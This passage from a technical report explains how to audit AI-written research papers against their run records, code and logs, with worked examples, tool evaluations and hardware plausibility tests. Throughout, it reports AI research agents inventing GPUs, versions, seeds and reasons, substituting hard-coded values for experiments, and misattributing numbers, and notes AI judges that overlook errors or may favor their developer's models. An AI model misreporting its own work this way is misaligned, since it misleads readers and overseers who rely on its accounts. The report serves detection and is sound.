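Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, found the same gap in SAGE, an agent they built on AutoResearchClaw. SAGE checks the numbers in tables, but its methods sections sometimes named libraries, datasets or statistical tests that the code had not used. One paper named the Friedman-1 dataset, although the experiment had used California Housing. Ma and colleagues consider checking such claims an open problem.

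A basic check should be easy to build, at least for hardware and software versions. A program could search the draft for known GPU names and for library names followed by a version number, and reject any that differ from the record. It would need exact matches. SAGE accepts numbers within 1% of a measured value to allow for rounding, and that rule would accept "PyTorch 2.10" when the record has PyTorch 2.11.

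Google's ScientistOne, which Meng and colleagues developed, checks descriptions of methods as well as numbers. Its writing model first produces an outline that tags every factual claim with its source, such as a line in a log. A program checks the tags, and a language model looks for contradictions and exaggeration. Another step turns the outline into a paper, and a verifier then checks each claim again. The methods section matched the code in 14 of 15 papers. The other paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed set of routing rules.

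In the same papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched their log lines to within 5%. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms. In one, the verifier mistook "80GB GPU" for an experimental result and compared it with an unrelated log line. If the verifier had used the run record as a source, it could have checked the claim against the GPU memory recorded there.

Where possible, a program should do the final check, not another language model. *PaperClaw* (2026) describes a reviewer of this kind, and a model's arguments can't make it accept an error. The agent corrects the draft and the program checks it again until no violations remain. The rules cover length and style, and a separate program checks the citations, but a laboratory could add rules for experimental details.

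| Method | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A request to leave out unknown facts | The model guesses anyway |
| Record in the context | The facts themselves | The model copies the wrong value |
| Placeholders | Exact copies, and an error when a field is missing | The model types a value directly |
| Check after drafting | Rejection of values that aren't in the record | The draft makes a claim that the check doesn't cover, such as a reason |

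### The same paragraph with and without the record

This constructed example is a shortened record of a run like the one in the previous section, except that the driver version query failed.

```json
{
  "run_id": "dropout-ablation-04",
  "gpu": {"model": "NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3", "count": 4},
  "driver_version": "Could not collect",
  "torch": "2.11.0+cu128",
  "settings": {
    "optimizer": "AdamW", "learning_rate": 0.0002, "epochs": 3,
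    "per_device_batch_size": 8, "accumulation_steps": 4
  },
  "derived": {"effective_batch_size": 128, "updates": 1200},
  "seeds": {"python": 18, "numpy": 18, "torch": 18},
  "wall_clock_seconds": 5280
}
```

Suppose the writing model doesn't have this record. It has only the results and the configuration file, which lists a learning rate of 0.0001 that the command line later replaced. It might write:

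> We run all experiments on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU using PyTorch 2.1. We train for 3 epochs with AdamW, a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.0001, which we selected by grid search. We report averages over three random seeds.

Only the optimizer and the number of epochs are right. The model invented the GPU, the number of GPUs, the PyTorch version, the grid search and the three seeds. The batch size of 8 and the learning rate of 0.0001 come from the configuration file, but 8 is the number of examples per GPU, and the run never used that learning rate.

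With placeholders, the model writes sentences like these:

```
We trained the model on {{gpu.count}} {{gpu.model}} GPUs
with PyTorch {{torch}}.
The GPU driver was version {{driver_version}}.
```

The build should stop at the last line. A simple template program might not stop, because the field does contain text, and would print "The GPU driver was version Could not collect." The program therefore needs a list of entries that count as missing. After the error, the author or the model replaces the sentence, and the finished paragraph reads:

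> We trained the model on 4 NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3 GPUs with PyTorch 2.11.0+cu128. We used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0002 for 3 epochs, or 1,200 updates. The effective batch size was 128 (8 examples per GPU, 4 GPUs and 4 accumulation steps). The run used one seed, 18, and took 88 minutes. We did not record the GPU driver version.

If a fact wasn't recorded, the paper should say "We did not record" and name the fact, without adding a likely value. "Presumably an A100" is a guess, and the next person to summarize the paper may drop the "presumably". The paper can include later evidence with its date, as the gene-silencing study did when it listed its two TITAN RTX cards only as current hardware. If a conclusion depends on the missing fact, as a claim about speed depends on the GPU, the authors should repeat the run or withdraw the conclusion. They can omit details that no reader would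 need.

### Errors that remain

A program can fill `{{settings.learning_rate}}` with a value copied accurately from the wrong run. To prevent this, each placeholder should include the run ID, and the results should come from the same run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking whether a number appears anywhere in the files accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers in their sample. The registry in AutoResearchClaw reduces this risk by searching only the values for the relevant condition.

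The sentence "All experiments used four H100s and an effective batch size of 128" becomes false if the agent runs a fifth experiment on a machine with two A100s, which halves the effective batch size to 64. The values in the sentence are still real, but they no longer apply to all the experiments. Before a draft can use "all", a program should check that the values are the same for every run in the paper. If they differ, the paper should list them by run.

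A model can report a real setting and invent the reason for it. It might write that it chose a learning rate of 0.0002 "because it gave the most stable training", when the number is right but the reason has no source. A placeholder for the number can't prevent this, because the invention is in the surrounding words. If the files contain a test of five learning rates, the paper can report that 0.0002 gave the lowest validation loss of the five. Otherwise it should give the value without a reason, unless a person who made the choice can supply one. Phrases such as "after tuning", "to ensure stability" and "following standard practice" should be checked for the same problem.

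**Details added during revision.** When a reviewer asks for the driver version, the model may add one to a draft that has already passed every check. The placeholder rule should therefore apply to revisions, and the build and check should be rerun after each one. AutoResearchClaw verifies numbers after revision. ScientistOne repeats its checks after composing the paper because rewording alone can introduce unsupported claims. If the record doesn't contain what the reviewer wants, the honest reply is either the same "We did not record" sentence or the result of a new experiment.

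### Rigid prose and visible gaps

One objection to placeholders is that they make every methods section sound alike and leave gaps that look careless. SAGE provides some evidence that the gaps look careless. When its checking program can't match a number in a table to a measured value, it replaces the number with dashes. In one biology paper, the abstract gave a measured growth rate of 0.4678 per hour, but the results table had dashes instead. Another table gave a ratio of running times as a 4 followed by dashes, and one blank cell was bolded as the best result in its column. An automated judge gave this paper 5 out of 10. It gave 6 to a paper on the same topic by a version of the system without SAGE's method of recovering from failed experiments, although that paper had measured nothing and made no claims about results.

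Software errors caused some of the gaps. The checking program misread the commas in large numbers and turned 13,365,000 into 13,---,000. One paper lost 24 real values this way before Ma and colleagues fixed the program. Human reviewers also complained about tables full of placeholders in papers by AutoResearchClaw.

These problems mostly come from deleting values after the model has written them. Ma and colleagues themselves suggest filling the table cells from the verified measurements instead. A placeholder that stops the build also avoids them, because no PDF exists until someone supplies the value or rewrites the sentence.

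The style suffers only slightly, because methods sections are already formulaic and the model can still choose the order and wording of everything except the values. If "NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3" is too clumsy, a program can derive a shorter display name from it, such as "H100 (80 GB)", and add that to the record.

A statement can also stay in the paper when one of its facts is missing. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a system that softens claims that go beyond the evidence instead of deleting them. For instance, if a log contains only the word "cuda", the paper can read "We trained the model on a GPU but did not record which one."

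## Auditing a draft against its code and logs

Even a methods section written from a run record needs checking, and many papers come from agents that kept no such record. An auditor splits the finished draft into individual claims and compares each one with the code and logs. Several teams published tools for this in 2026. The tools check results fairly well, but most skip the GPU name, library versions and batch size, so somebody has to check those separately.

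### From claim to verdict

The procedure is the same for a person and for a program.

1. Split the text into claims that could be true or false independently. "We trained on four H100s with PyTorch 2.11" contains three: the GPU model, the number of GPUs and the PyTorch version.
2. Decide which file should settle each claim before searching for the value. For a GPU this is the run record, for a learning rate the final settings of the run, and for data handling the version of the code that ran.
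3. Confirm that the file belongs to the run in question. The grading instructions in *RECLAIM* tell the grader to find the command in the log, look at its exit code and running time, and compare the timestamps of the output files with the time of the run. A file left over from an earlier run can contain a convincing number.
4. Compare the values. Measured quantities may differ by rounding, but names and version numbers have to agree.
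5. Return "matches", "contradicts" or "not recorded", and note the file and line.

A claim matches the record if the right file holds the same value for the same thing, and contradicts it if that file holds a different value. If no file settles the claim, it is marked "not recorded". Even careful projects have claims like this. *Agora* (2026) describes research by a group of AI agents that shared their work through a Git repository. When the researchers checked their own account against the files, they found that the verification records mentioned hardware only in free text, and that nobody had saved the exact versions of the software dependencies. If the paper had named a PyTorch version, an auditor could not have confirmed or refuted it from those files.

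A contradiction may also have an innocent explanation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, compares values in papers with the released code and reserves the word "mismatch" for a paper that states one value where the code states another. It has separate labels for a repository that is newer than the paper, a component missing from the repository, a paper that disagrees with itself, and a comparison that the survey's program couldn't settle. The survey team contacted each mismatched paper's authors before posting the survey. *ReproBridge* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, similarly uses a second model, called the Refuter. Whenever the auditing model proposes to reject a measurement, the Refuter tries to overturn that decision.

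### Checking results by reading and running the code

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed audit of AI-written results so far. Some of the team had also worked on MLR-Bench. The tool, FabScore, gives a coding agent the paper and its code. The agent first extracts every result from the tables, figures and results section, then checks the code and any stored logs for conflicts with each result. If reading doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the code. Finally, it assigns one of six verdicts.

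| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or a new run supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported value conflicts with the logs or a new run | 3.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The agent can't decide | 28.8% for both |

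The claims came from 144 papers, and the three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2%. In almost half of the experiment fabrications, a simulated or hard-coded value replaced part of the experiment. Result fabrications were often easy to expose, because about 86% of them conflicted with a log already in the repository. FabScore also counts a number from the wrong run as a result fabrication, so this category includes misattributions.

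A checker's precision is the share of its findings that are correct, and its recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. To measure precision, Chen and colleagues had six researchers examine what FabScore flagged in 30 of the papers. The researchers confirmed 142 of 144 findings (98.6%) when FabScore used Claude Code as its agent, and 270 of 337 (80.1%) when it used Codex. Of Codex's 67 false alarms, 54 were claims for which the researchers saw too little evidence to decide. FabScore's instructions forbid calling a claim fabricated just because the code is missing, but Codex apparently still flagged claims too readily when there was little evidence.

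The researchers did not measure recall, because they checked only claims that FabScore had already flagged. But comparing the two agents suggests an upper limit on Claude Code's recall. If both agents divided the papers into claims the same way, the 30 papers contained at least the 270 fabrications confirmed for Codex, and Claude Code found at most 142 of them, or 53%. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full set of 144 papers because of its precision, so the true rate of fabrication there may be well above 21.2%.

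FabScore still found far more fabrications than ordinary AI reviewers did. The 144 papers included 54 submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. FabScore found 1,027 fabrications in 38 of them, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 (13.8%). Of the 49 reviews that caught something, most had noticed that the paper contradicted itself, and only about two had noticed a difference between the paper and the code.

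### Code that reproduces the result but not the method

Rerunning an experiment can confirm a number even when the paper misdescribes how the program produces it. For this reason ReAgent, a tool introduced in *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), makes both static and dynamic checks. The static checks compare the paper's claims, including the settings it reports, with the repository without running any code. The dynamic checks run the experiments and compare the output with the paper.

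Shen and colleagues tested it on repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated system that searches for better-performing AI models. Only 96 of the 188 repositories were complete enough to audit. Of the other 92, three lacked a report, ten lacked source code, and 79 lacked data or trained model files. They rightly counted these as unverifiable and left them out of the error rate.

Their own manual audit found at least one static problem in 28 of the 96. The most common was code that differed substantially from the described method (10 cases), followed by leaks of test data or answers into training (7). Four cases fell under "Fabricated Experimental Hyperparameters", the category closest to this report's subject, which covers settings that the paper states but the code omits or fixes at an arbitrary value. An omitted setting is not necessarily fabricated, because it may have come from a command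 line that nobody saved. In that case the right verdict is "not recorded".

ReAgent identified 23 of the 28 faulty repositories. Its published accuracy of 78% implies that it also raised 16 false alarms, so about 59% of the repositories it flagged were faulty. Codex, running on the same model (GPT-5.4) without ReAgent's procedure, found 19 and raised 47 false alarms. ReAgent's accuracy is only seven percentage points higher than the 71% a tool would score by declaring every repository clean.

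Of the 33 repositories whose reported numbers could be reproduced, eight had a static problem that rerunning the code alone would have missed. ReAgent's static checks caught seven of the eight. Rerunning the code can also miss errors in a methods section. If a paper reports a learning rate of 0.0001 but the script uses 0.0002, running the script will reproduce the published score without revealing the false setting.

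The dynamic checks have a separate verdict, "Blocked", for experiments that can't run properly. One repository reported an image quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could only reach 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, presumably from a failed download. A simpler tool would have reported the 1.58 gap as a contradiction.

### Tracing a number to the right experiment

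Checking that a number appears somewhere in the agent's files isn't enough, because most unsupported numbers do appear there, but for a different quantity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 211 results by hand and found 53 unsupported. Of those, 47 appeared in the files for something else, and six had no source. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way. In one paper, a standard deviation of 0.045 was reported as an average error. In another, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

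They wrote a program that looks for the right source without using a language model. It works in three steps.

**Matching.** The program takes each number v from the paper and looks for stored values u that round to it. If v has d decimal places, the condition is

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages it also tries 100 × u, so that 8.04% can match a stored 0.0804.

**Context score.** For each match, the program compares C, the set of content words around the number in the paper, with E, the set of words in the stored value's label, line and file path:

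score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Suppose the sentence has 8 content words, the stored entry has 6, and they share 3. Together they contain 11 different words, so the score is 3/√(11 × 8), or 0.32. If the sentence has 16 content words and still shares 3 with the entry, the score falls to 0.17. This is one reason the program misses correct claims in sentences that report many numbers.

**Decoys.** A good score could be a coincidence, especially in a large file with many similar labels. The program therefore repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, v + k × 10⁻ᵈ for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10, and calculates

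p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

It certifies the claim if the score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. If even one decoy scores as well as the real number, p rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, so the real number must outscore all ten decoys.

Two cases from the sample show the difference this makes. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, and certified the claim because no decoy scored as high. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 stored values. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program did not certify the claim. The human labels agreed with both decisions, marking the first source as right and the second as wrong.

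The program certified 85 claims, of which 78 (92%) were correct. Given the same evidence as the human annotators, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the correct claims, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. Accepting only the claims that both approved worked best. Among claims not used for tuning, both approved 52, and 51 of those were correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the program certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

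### A second judge passes twice as many papers

The judge in *Into the Unknown* was GPT-6-Astra. To see how far the verdicts depended on the choice of judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again with the same prompt and criteria. GPT-6-Astra had passed six of the 30 on integrity, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed twelve. The two disagreed on eight papers.

Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents. Opus 5.5 was more lenient toward these papers than GPT-6-Astra was, so self-grading probably doesn't explain their good results, although the sample contained only eight of them. Compared with GPT-6-Astra, Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents. That could be favoritism toward its own developer's models, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, and the two judges ran in different software. A pass rate therefore means little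 unless the auditor names the judge and its setup.

A judge can also overlook most of a paper's numbers. GPT-6-Astra rated papers by Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as those by GPT-5.6-Sol, but the program certified only 14% of the numbers in the Opus 5.5 papers, compared with 63% in the GPT-5.6-Sol papers. The judge had an average of 2.4 questions per paper about the source of numbers, so it probably checked little beyond a few headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, since they haven't labeled enough of the Opus 5.5 papers to confirm it.

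### How many errors remain after a check

Recall is easiest to measure when the errors are already known. In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real differences between papers and their code from complaints on GitHub and published reproduction attempts. They gave the papers and code to 22 language models, and the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found only 43 of the 92 (46.7%). The models did worst when the paper left out an important step that was in the code, because the text contained no cue to look for it.

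Newer systems find more of these cases. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 found 54 of the same 92 cases, while their own system, also built on GPT-5.4, found 74. Some of Dude's agents take claims from the paper and look for them in the code, while others take notable parts of the code and look for them in the paper. A simple version of this two-way search found 69 but raised 24 false alarms, because the agents reported trivial code and read too much into vague sentences. Dude adds a filter for trivial differences and has the agents check unclear claims against the paper's wording, which reduced the false alarms to five. The figures of 43 and 54 aren't strictly comparable, because each team used a different language model to decide whether a reported difference was one of the known ones.

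Suppose a draft contains eight false claims, and a checker has the same chance of finding each one.

| Checker | Recall | False claims left, on average | Chance of finding all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models tested by Baumgärtner and Gurevych | 46.7% | 4.3 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 58.7% | 3.3 | 1.4% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 1.6 | 18% |

Even the weakest of these checkers has a 99% chance of finding at least one of the eight errors. The real odds are probably lower, because a checker that misses one hard-to-find error tends to miss others too. Finding a problem is still much easier than showing that a draft has none. If the authors correct the four errors the checker found and run it again, it may report no errors even though four remain. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider low recall more dangerous than false alarms because a person can dismiss a false alarm, but nothing prompts anyone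 to look at an error the checker missed.

### The claims these tools skip

FabScore's human-checked sample included "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", the paper with the false V100 claim. FabScore could not have caught that error, because its instructions limit the agent to extracting what the experiment measured and exclude what the researchers set. The instructions list "H100 x 8 GPUs", "batch size 32" and "3 random seeds" among the examples of text to ignore.

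The other tools have similar gaps. The program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues ignores whole numbers, including most batch sizes and seed counts, and numbers with only one significant digit, such as a learning rate of 0.0001. It would extract the 1.9 from "PyTorch 1.9" but search for it among the results, where it might match a training loss. The human annotators labeled settings "not a claim". Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude a wrong default setting if the user could correct it through a configuration file or the command line. Google's ScientistOne team reported that methods sections matched the code, but according to Meng and colleagues, only a fundamentally different algorithm counted as a mismatch, so those figures provide little information about settings.

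| Tool | "Batch size 64" | "V100" |
|---|---|---|
| FabScore | Skipped by instruction | Skipped by instruction |
| Program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Skipped as a whole number | Not treated as a number |
| SciCoQA | Excluded if a configuration file could set it | Not in its categories |
| Dude | Extracted as a training setting | Not in its categories |
| ReAgent | Covered by its category for settings | Not in its categories |

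These choices make sense for their purpose, because most readers care more about results than settings, and rerunning the code can test a result but not a detail such as which GPU the original run used. But an auditor can check any settings that the files contain. The original judge in *Into the Unknown* caught a paper that claimed 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The guidance for agents in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) warns that a seed count or training budget that contradicts the logs will halve the write-up's score.

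### An audit of one methods paragraph

The following constructed draft describes the run "dropout-ablation-03", whose complete record appears in the section on recording hardware and settings.

> We trained the model on four NVIDIA H100 GPUs with PyTorch 2.11 and CUDA 13.0. We used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001, which we chose by grid search. Training took 5.8 hours. Two AMD EPYC processors prepared the data.

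The auditor also has the configuration file that the run started from:

```yaml
# base.yaml
learning_rate: 0.0001
batch_size: 8
epochs: 3
```

The paragraph contains nine claims.

| Claim | What should settle it | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPUs were H100s | `gpu.model` in the record | NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3 | Matches |
| There were four | `gpu.count` | 4 | Matches |
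| PyTorch 2.11 | `packages_imported.torch` | 2.11.0+cu128 | Matches |
| CUDA 13.0 | `cuda_used_to_build_torch` | 12.8 | Contradicts |
| Batch size 128 | `derived.effective_batch_size` | 128 | Matches |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | `settings.learning_rate` | 0.0002 | Contradicts |
| Chosen by grid search | Records of runs with other learning rates | None | Not recorded |
| Training took 5.8 hours | `wall_clock_seconds` | 5,256 seconds, or 1.46 hours | Contradicts |
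| Two AMD EPYC processors | A field for the processor | No such field | Not recorded |

All three contradicted values appear in the files. In the record, 13.0 is the latest CUDA version that the driver supports, and 5.84 is the number of GPU-hours (four GPUs for 1.46 hours each). The learning rate of 0.0001 comes from `base.yaml`, but the command line replaced it with 0.0002. A program that only searched the files for each value would have accepted all three.

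An auditor who compared the draft with `base.yaml` alone would have accepted the false learning rate and rejected the correct batch size. The auditor therefore has to choose the source before looking at the values, starting with the run's final settings. If those are missing, the auditor can use the configuration file and the defaults in the code, but only if nothing could have overridden them.

To check the unrecorded grid search, the auditor can look through the other run records and the version history for runs that differ only in the learning rate. If there are none, the authors should delete the phrase unless a person remembers making the comparison. To check the unrecorded claim about the processors, the auditor can ask the cluster's administrators what `gpu-node-17`, the host named in the record, contained in November 2026.

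If neither search finds anything, the corrected paragraph would read:

> We trained the model on four NVIDIA H100 GPUs with PyTorch 2.11, built for CUDA 12.8. We used an effective batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0002. Training took 88 minutes, or 5.8 GPU-hours.

A short program can check seven of the nine claims, since each corresponds to one field of the record. Someone has to list those fields once and decide how much rounding to allow. For the other two claims, someone has to judge what would count as evidence of the grid search and ask a person about the processors.

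Without the run record, the same audit would have failed. The GPUs, both software versions and the training time would be "not recorded" unless the logs mentioned them.

### "Not recorded" does not mean "false"

Many claims that fail to check out are still true. In the last sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled, their program certified about 23% of the claims, and roughly 95% of those were correct. Human annotators judged that about 57% of the remaining claims also had a proper source. At these rates, someone who rejected every uncertified claim in a set of 100 would reject 77 claims, of which about 44 were properly supported.

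A combined rate can hide whether claims are false or only unverifiable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited four research systems, including their own, and calculated a "claim drift rate" that counts both confirmed mismatches and claims nobody could verify. On one task, the system InternAgent-1.5 had a rate of 100% for claims that its code implemented the described design, because all 16 claims were unverifiable; none was a confirmed mismatch. Across the three systems built by other teams, 86 of 114 such claims were unverifiable and two were confirmed mismatches. Wang and colleagues publish the two counts separately, and any audit of experimental details should do the same.

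An attempt to rerun a paper's code can fail for reasons that don't suggest a problem with the paper. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports an audit of 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X 2026 conference. An AI agent tried to reproduce each one after each paper's authors had stated what their code could and couldn't reproduce. The agent failed in 85 cases but judged that 68 of them gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. For example, a full run may take too long for a conference to repeat, or privacy rules may prevent the authors from sharing the data. Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something that needed clarification or repair.

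When the finding for a claim is "not recorded", authors auditing their own draft should remove the claim or state that they did not record the fact. A reviewer should treat the claim as an open question, since the authors may know the answer from a source outside the files. Neither should count the claim as fabricated or confirmed.

Even a contradiction is worth checking again before anyone makes it public. Dong and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a constructed paper that reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, while the code prints 0.64 and 0.36. The printed values are the squares of the reported ones, which suggests that the code left out a square root and that the paper may be right. They also mention a real case from a reproduction project at ICML 2026. The organizers announced that a paper's result was incorrect, then had to withdraw the claim when they found that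 the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

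## Testing a paper when only its text is available, and what to ask of the authors

Most reviewers get only the manuscript, so they can't compare a claim with the code and logs behind it, but they can check whether it is possible. For many claims about hardware, software versions, memory and training time, they can do this with documentation published by manufacturers and software projects. If a claim fails the check, that is a reason to ask the authors about it, but not proof that anyone invented the detail, because most conflicts with the documentation have an innocent explanation.

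### Dates and versions

The simplest test is whether a product existed when the authors did the work. PyTorch's *Deprecation of CUDA 11.6 and Python 3.7 Support* (2023) gave March 2023 as the target date for PyTorch 2.0, so a paper from January 2023 that reports PyTorch 2.0 names a version that wasn't yet finished. The authors could have used a nightly build, an unfinished version that the project publishes every day. If the paper was revised, the test should use the revision date, since the authors may have rerun their experiments.

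This test rarely catches a language model, because models tend to guess values from older papers. The V100 came out in 2017, so it can't be too new for a recent paper. It isn't suspiciously old either. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) about dropping support for three old GPU generations describes the V100's generation, Volta, as the most widely deployed of the three.

The next test is whether the stated versions work together. PyTorch 2.0 needs Python 3.8 or later, so a paper that reports it with Python 3.7 has at least one version wrong. According to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*, release 2.12 has no ready-made build for CUDA 12.8, so that pair needs an explanation whatever the GPU. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.0* release notes give 580 as the minimum driver version for CUDA 13 and 525 for CUDA 12, apart from a special compatibility mode, so a report of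 CUDA 13.0 with driver 535 should prompt a question.

The software also has to support the GPU. PyTorch publishes several builds of each release, and each build supports a particular list of GPU generations. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* lists three builds for that release:

| Build of PyTorch 2.11 | V100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA 12.6 | Yes | Yes |
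| CUDA 12.8 | No | Yes |
| CUDA 13.0 | No | Yes |

A paper that reports PyTorch 2.11 and CUDA 12.8 on a V100 doesn't match any of these builds, but its authors could have compiled PyTorch themselves. That is possible even for release 2.15, the first with no ready-made build for the V100.

A paper that reports CUDA 13.0 on a V100 is more likely to contain an honest mistake about the CUDA version than an invented detail. The combination looks impossible because NVIDIA dropped V100 support from the compiler and libraries in CUDA 13.0. But according to NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, the driver released with that version still runs the V100, and programs built with older CUDA versions keep working on it. `nvidia-smi` would print 13.0 on such a machine, and an author who copied that number into the paper would report the right GPU and the wrong CUDA version. The reviewer should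 ask which CUDA version PyTorch was built with before doubting the V100.

Version tests are weakest when a model has guessed every detail in a sentence, because its guesses tend to come from the same period and fit together. "PyTorch 1.9 on a single NVIDIA V100", for example, is a compatible combination. If the denoising paper had correctly named the H100 but still guessed PyTorch 1.9, a reviewer could have asked how a 2021 release ran on a 2022 chip.

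### Precision and memory

Papers often state the number format used in training, and older chips don't support every format. A table published by ALCF (2021), the supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, lists only float16 for the V100's Tensor Cores, the units that do fast matrix arithmetic. NVIDIA added bfloat16 in the next data center generation, the A100. If a paper reports bfloat16 training on a V100, there is therefore reason to doubt the stated format, the stated GPU or both.

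The problem may be small, because software handles the mismatch in different ways. In the forum post *AI Chatbot*, a program would not start and recommended float16 instead. In *vLLM Tensor Parallel Workers Not Completing Initialization*, a program switched from bfloat16 to float16 with only a warning. An author who read the configuration file after such a run would report bfloat16 in good faith. A user in the thread *Bfloat16 on nvidia V100 gpu* multiplied two small bfloat16 matrices on a V100, although PyTorch's check reported no support. Another reply in the thread contradicts this test, saying that such operations fail on this generation. Either way, a V100 has no fast bfloat16 arithmetic, so a large bfloat16 training run on one would be an odd choice.

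Memory is a firmer limit. When a program trains a model with the common optimizer Adam and mixed precision, each parameter typically needs about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 7 × 16 = 112 GB, not counting the intermediate results that the program stores for each batch. A V100 has 16 or 32 GB according to NVIDIA, and the standard H100 has 80 GB, so neither can hold all this on a single card.

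Authors can get around the memory limit in several ways, and careful authors would say which they used. They can split the model across GPUs, move part of the data to the computer's main memory, or store Adam's averages in a smaller format. If all the numbers are stored in 16 bits, each parameter takes 8 bytes and the total falls to 56 GB, which fits on an H100. Many people who "fine-tune a 7B model" train a small set of added parameters and leave the original weights fixed. Those weights take 14 GB in a 16-bit format, so a 32 GB V100 may be enough. The test therefore works best on a specific claim, such as "we trained all parameters with Adam in mixed precision on one GPU".

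### Is the training time possible?

For the language models in common use, a standard estimate of the arithmetic in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. This estimate leaves out some of the work on long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

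Suppose a paper describes training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

NVIDIA rates the fastest common version of the V100 at 125 teraflops for this kind of work, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Real programs reach only part of that speed. At 40%, a reasonable figure for a well-written program, the V100 does 5 × 10¹³ operations per second:

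1.2 × 10²⁰ / (5 × 10¹³) = 2.4 million seconds, or about 28 days

The H100's specifications are easy to misread. NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit formats, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), the starred figures assume sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic, and the speed without it is half as high. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so the right figure is about 989 teraflops. At 40% of that, training takes about 3.5 days, whereas a reviewer who missed the asterisk would get 1.8 days.

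| One GPU | Maximum speed (teraflops) | Time at 40% | Time at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 32-bit numbers | 15.7 | 221 days | 88 days |
| V100, 16-bit numbers | 125 | 28 days | 11 days |
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 989 | 3.5 days | 1.4 days |

The last column matters most to a reviewer because it gives a limit that no program can beat. Suppose the paper reports four days of training on one V100. That would require 347 teraflops, 2.8 times the card's maximum. The same four days on an H100 would require 35% of that card's maximum, which is ordinary. This is the pattern to expect when the AI writing the paper copies a real training time from the log and invents the GPU. Checking memory would not reveal the problem, since a model of this size needs about 16 GB and would probably fit on a 32 GB V100.

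The number of GPUs can explain the conflict. Authors sometimes write "a V100 machine" when they mean a server with eight cards, and eight V100s at 40% would also finish in about 3.5 days. Precision matters just as much, because even 28 days on one V100 is impossible if the paper specifies ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

The test can show that a reported run time is too short for the GPU the paper names, but it can hardly show that one is too long, because slow data loading or bad code can waste almost any amount of time. If the run took 28 days on a V100 and the paper names an H100, the time would look inefficient but possible.

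### Agreement within the paper

Papers often describe the same run in the main text, an appendix and a checklist, so a reviewer can compare the descriptions without any outside documentation. If the appendix lists eight GPUs for 12 hours and the checklist lists a total of 40 GPU-hours, at least one of the figures is wrong, because 8 × 12 is 96. The same check works for the number of seeds, the batch size and the number of training steps. AI reviewers caught some of the fabrications in the FabScore audit this way.

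A contradiction doesn't show which statement is false. Both may be true if they describe different runs, such as a short test and the final experiment. Agreement doesn't show that a statement is true either, because a language model that writes all three passages can repeat the same invented detail in each.

### Impossible statistics and suspicious tables

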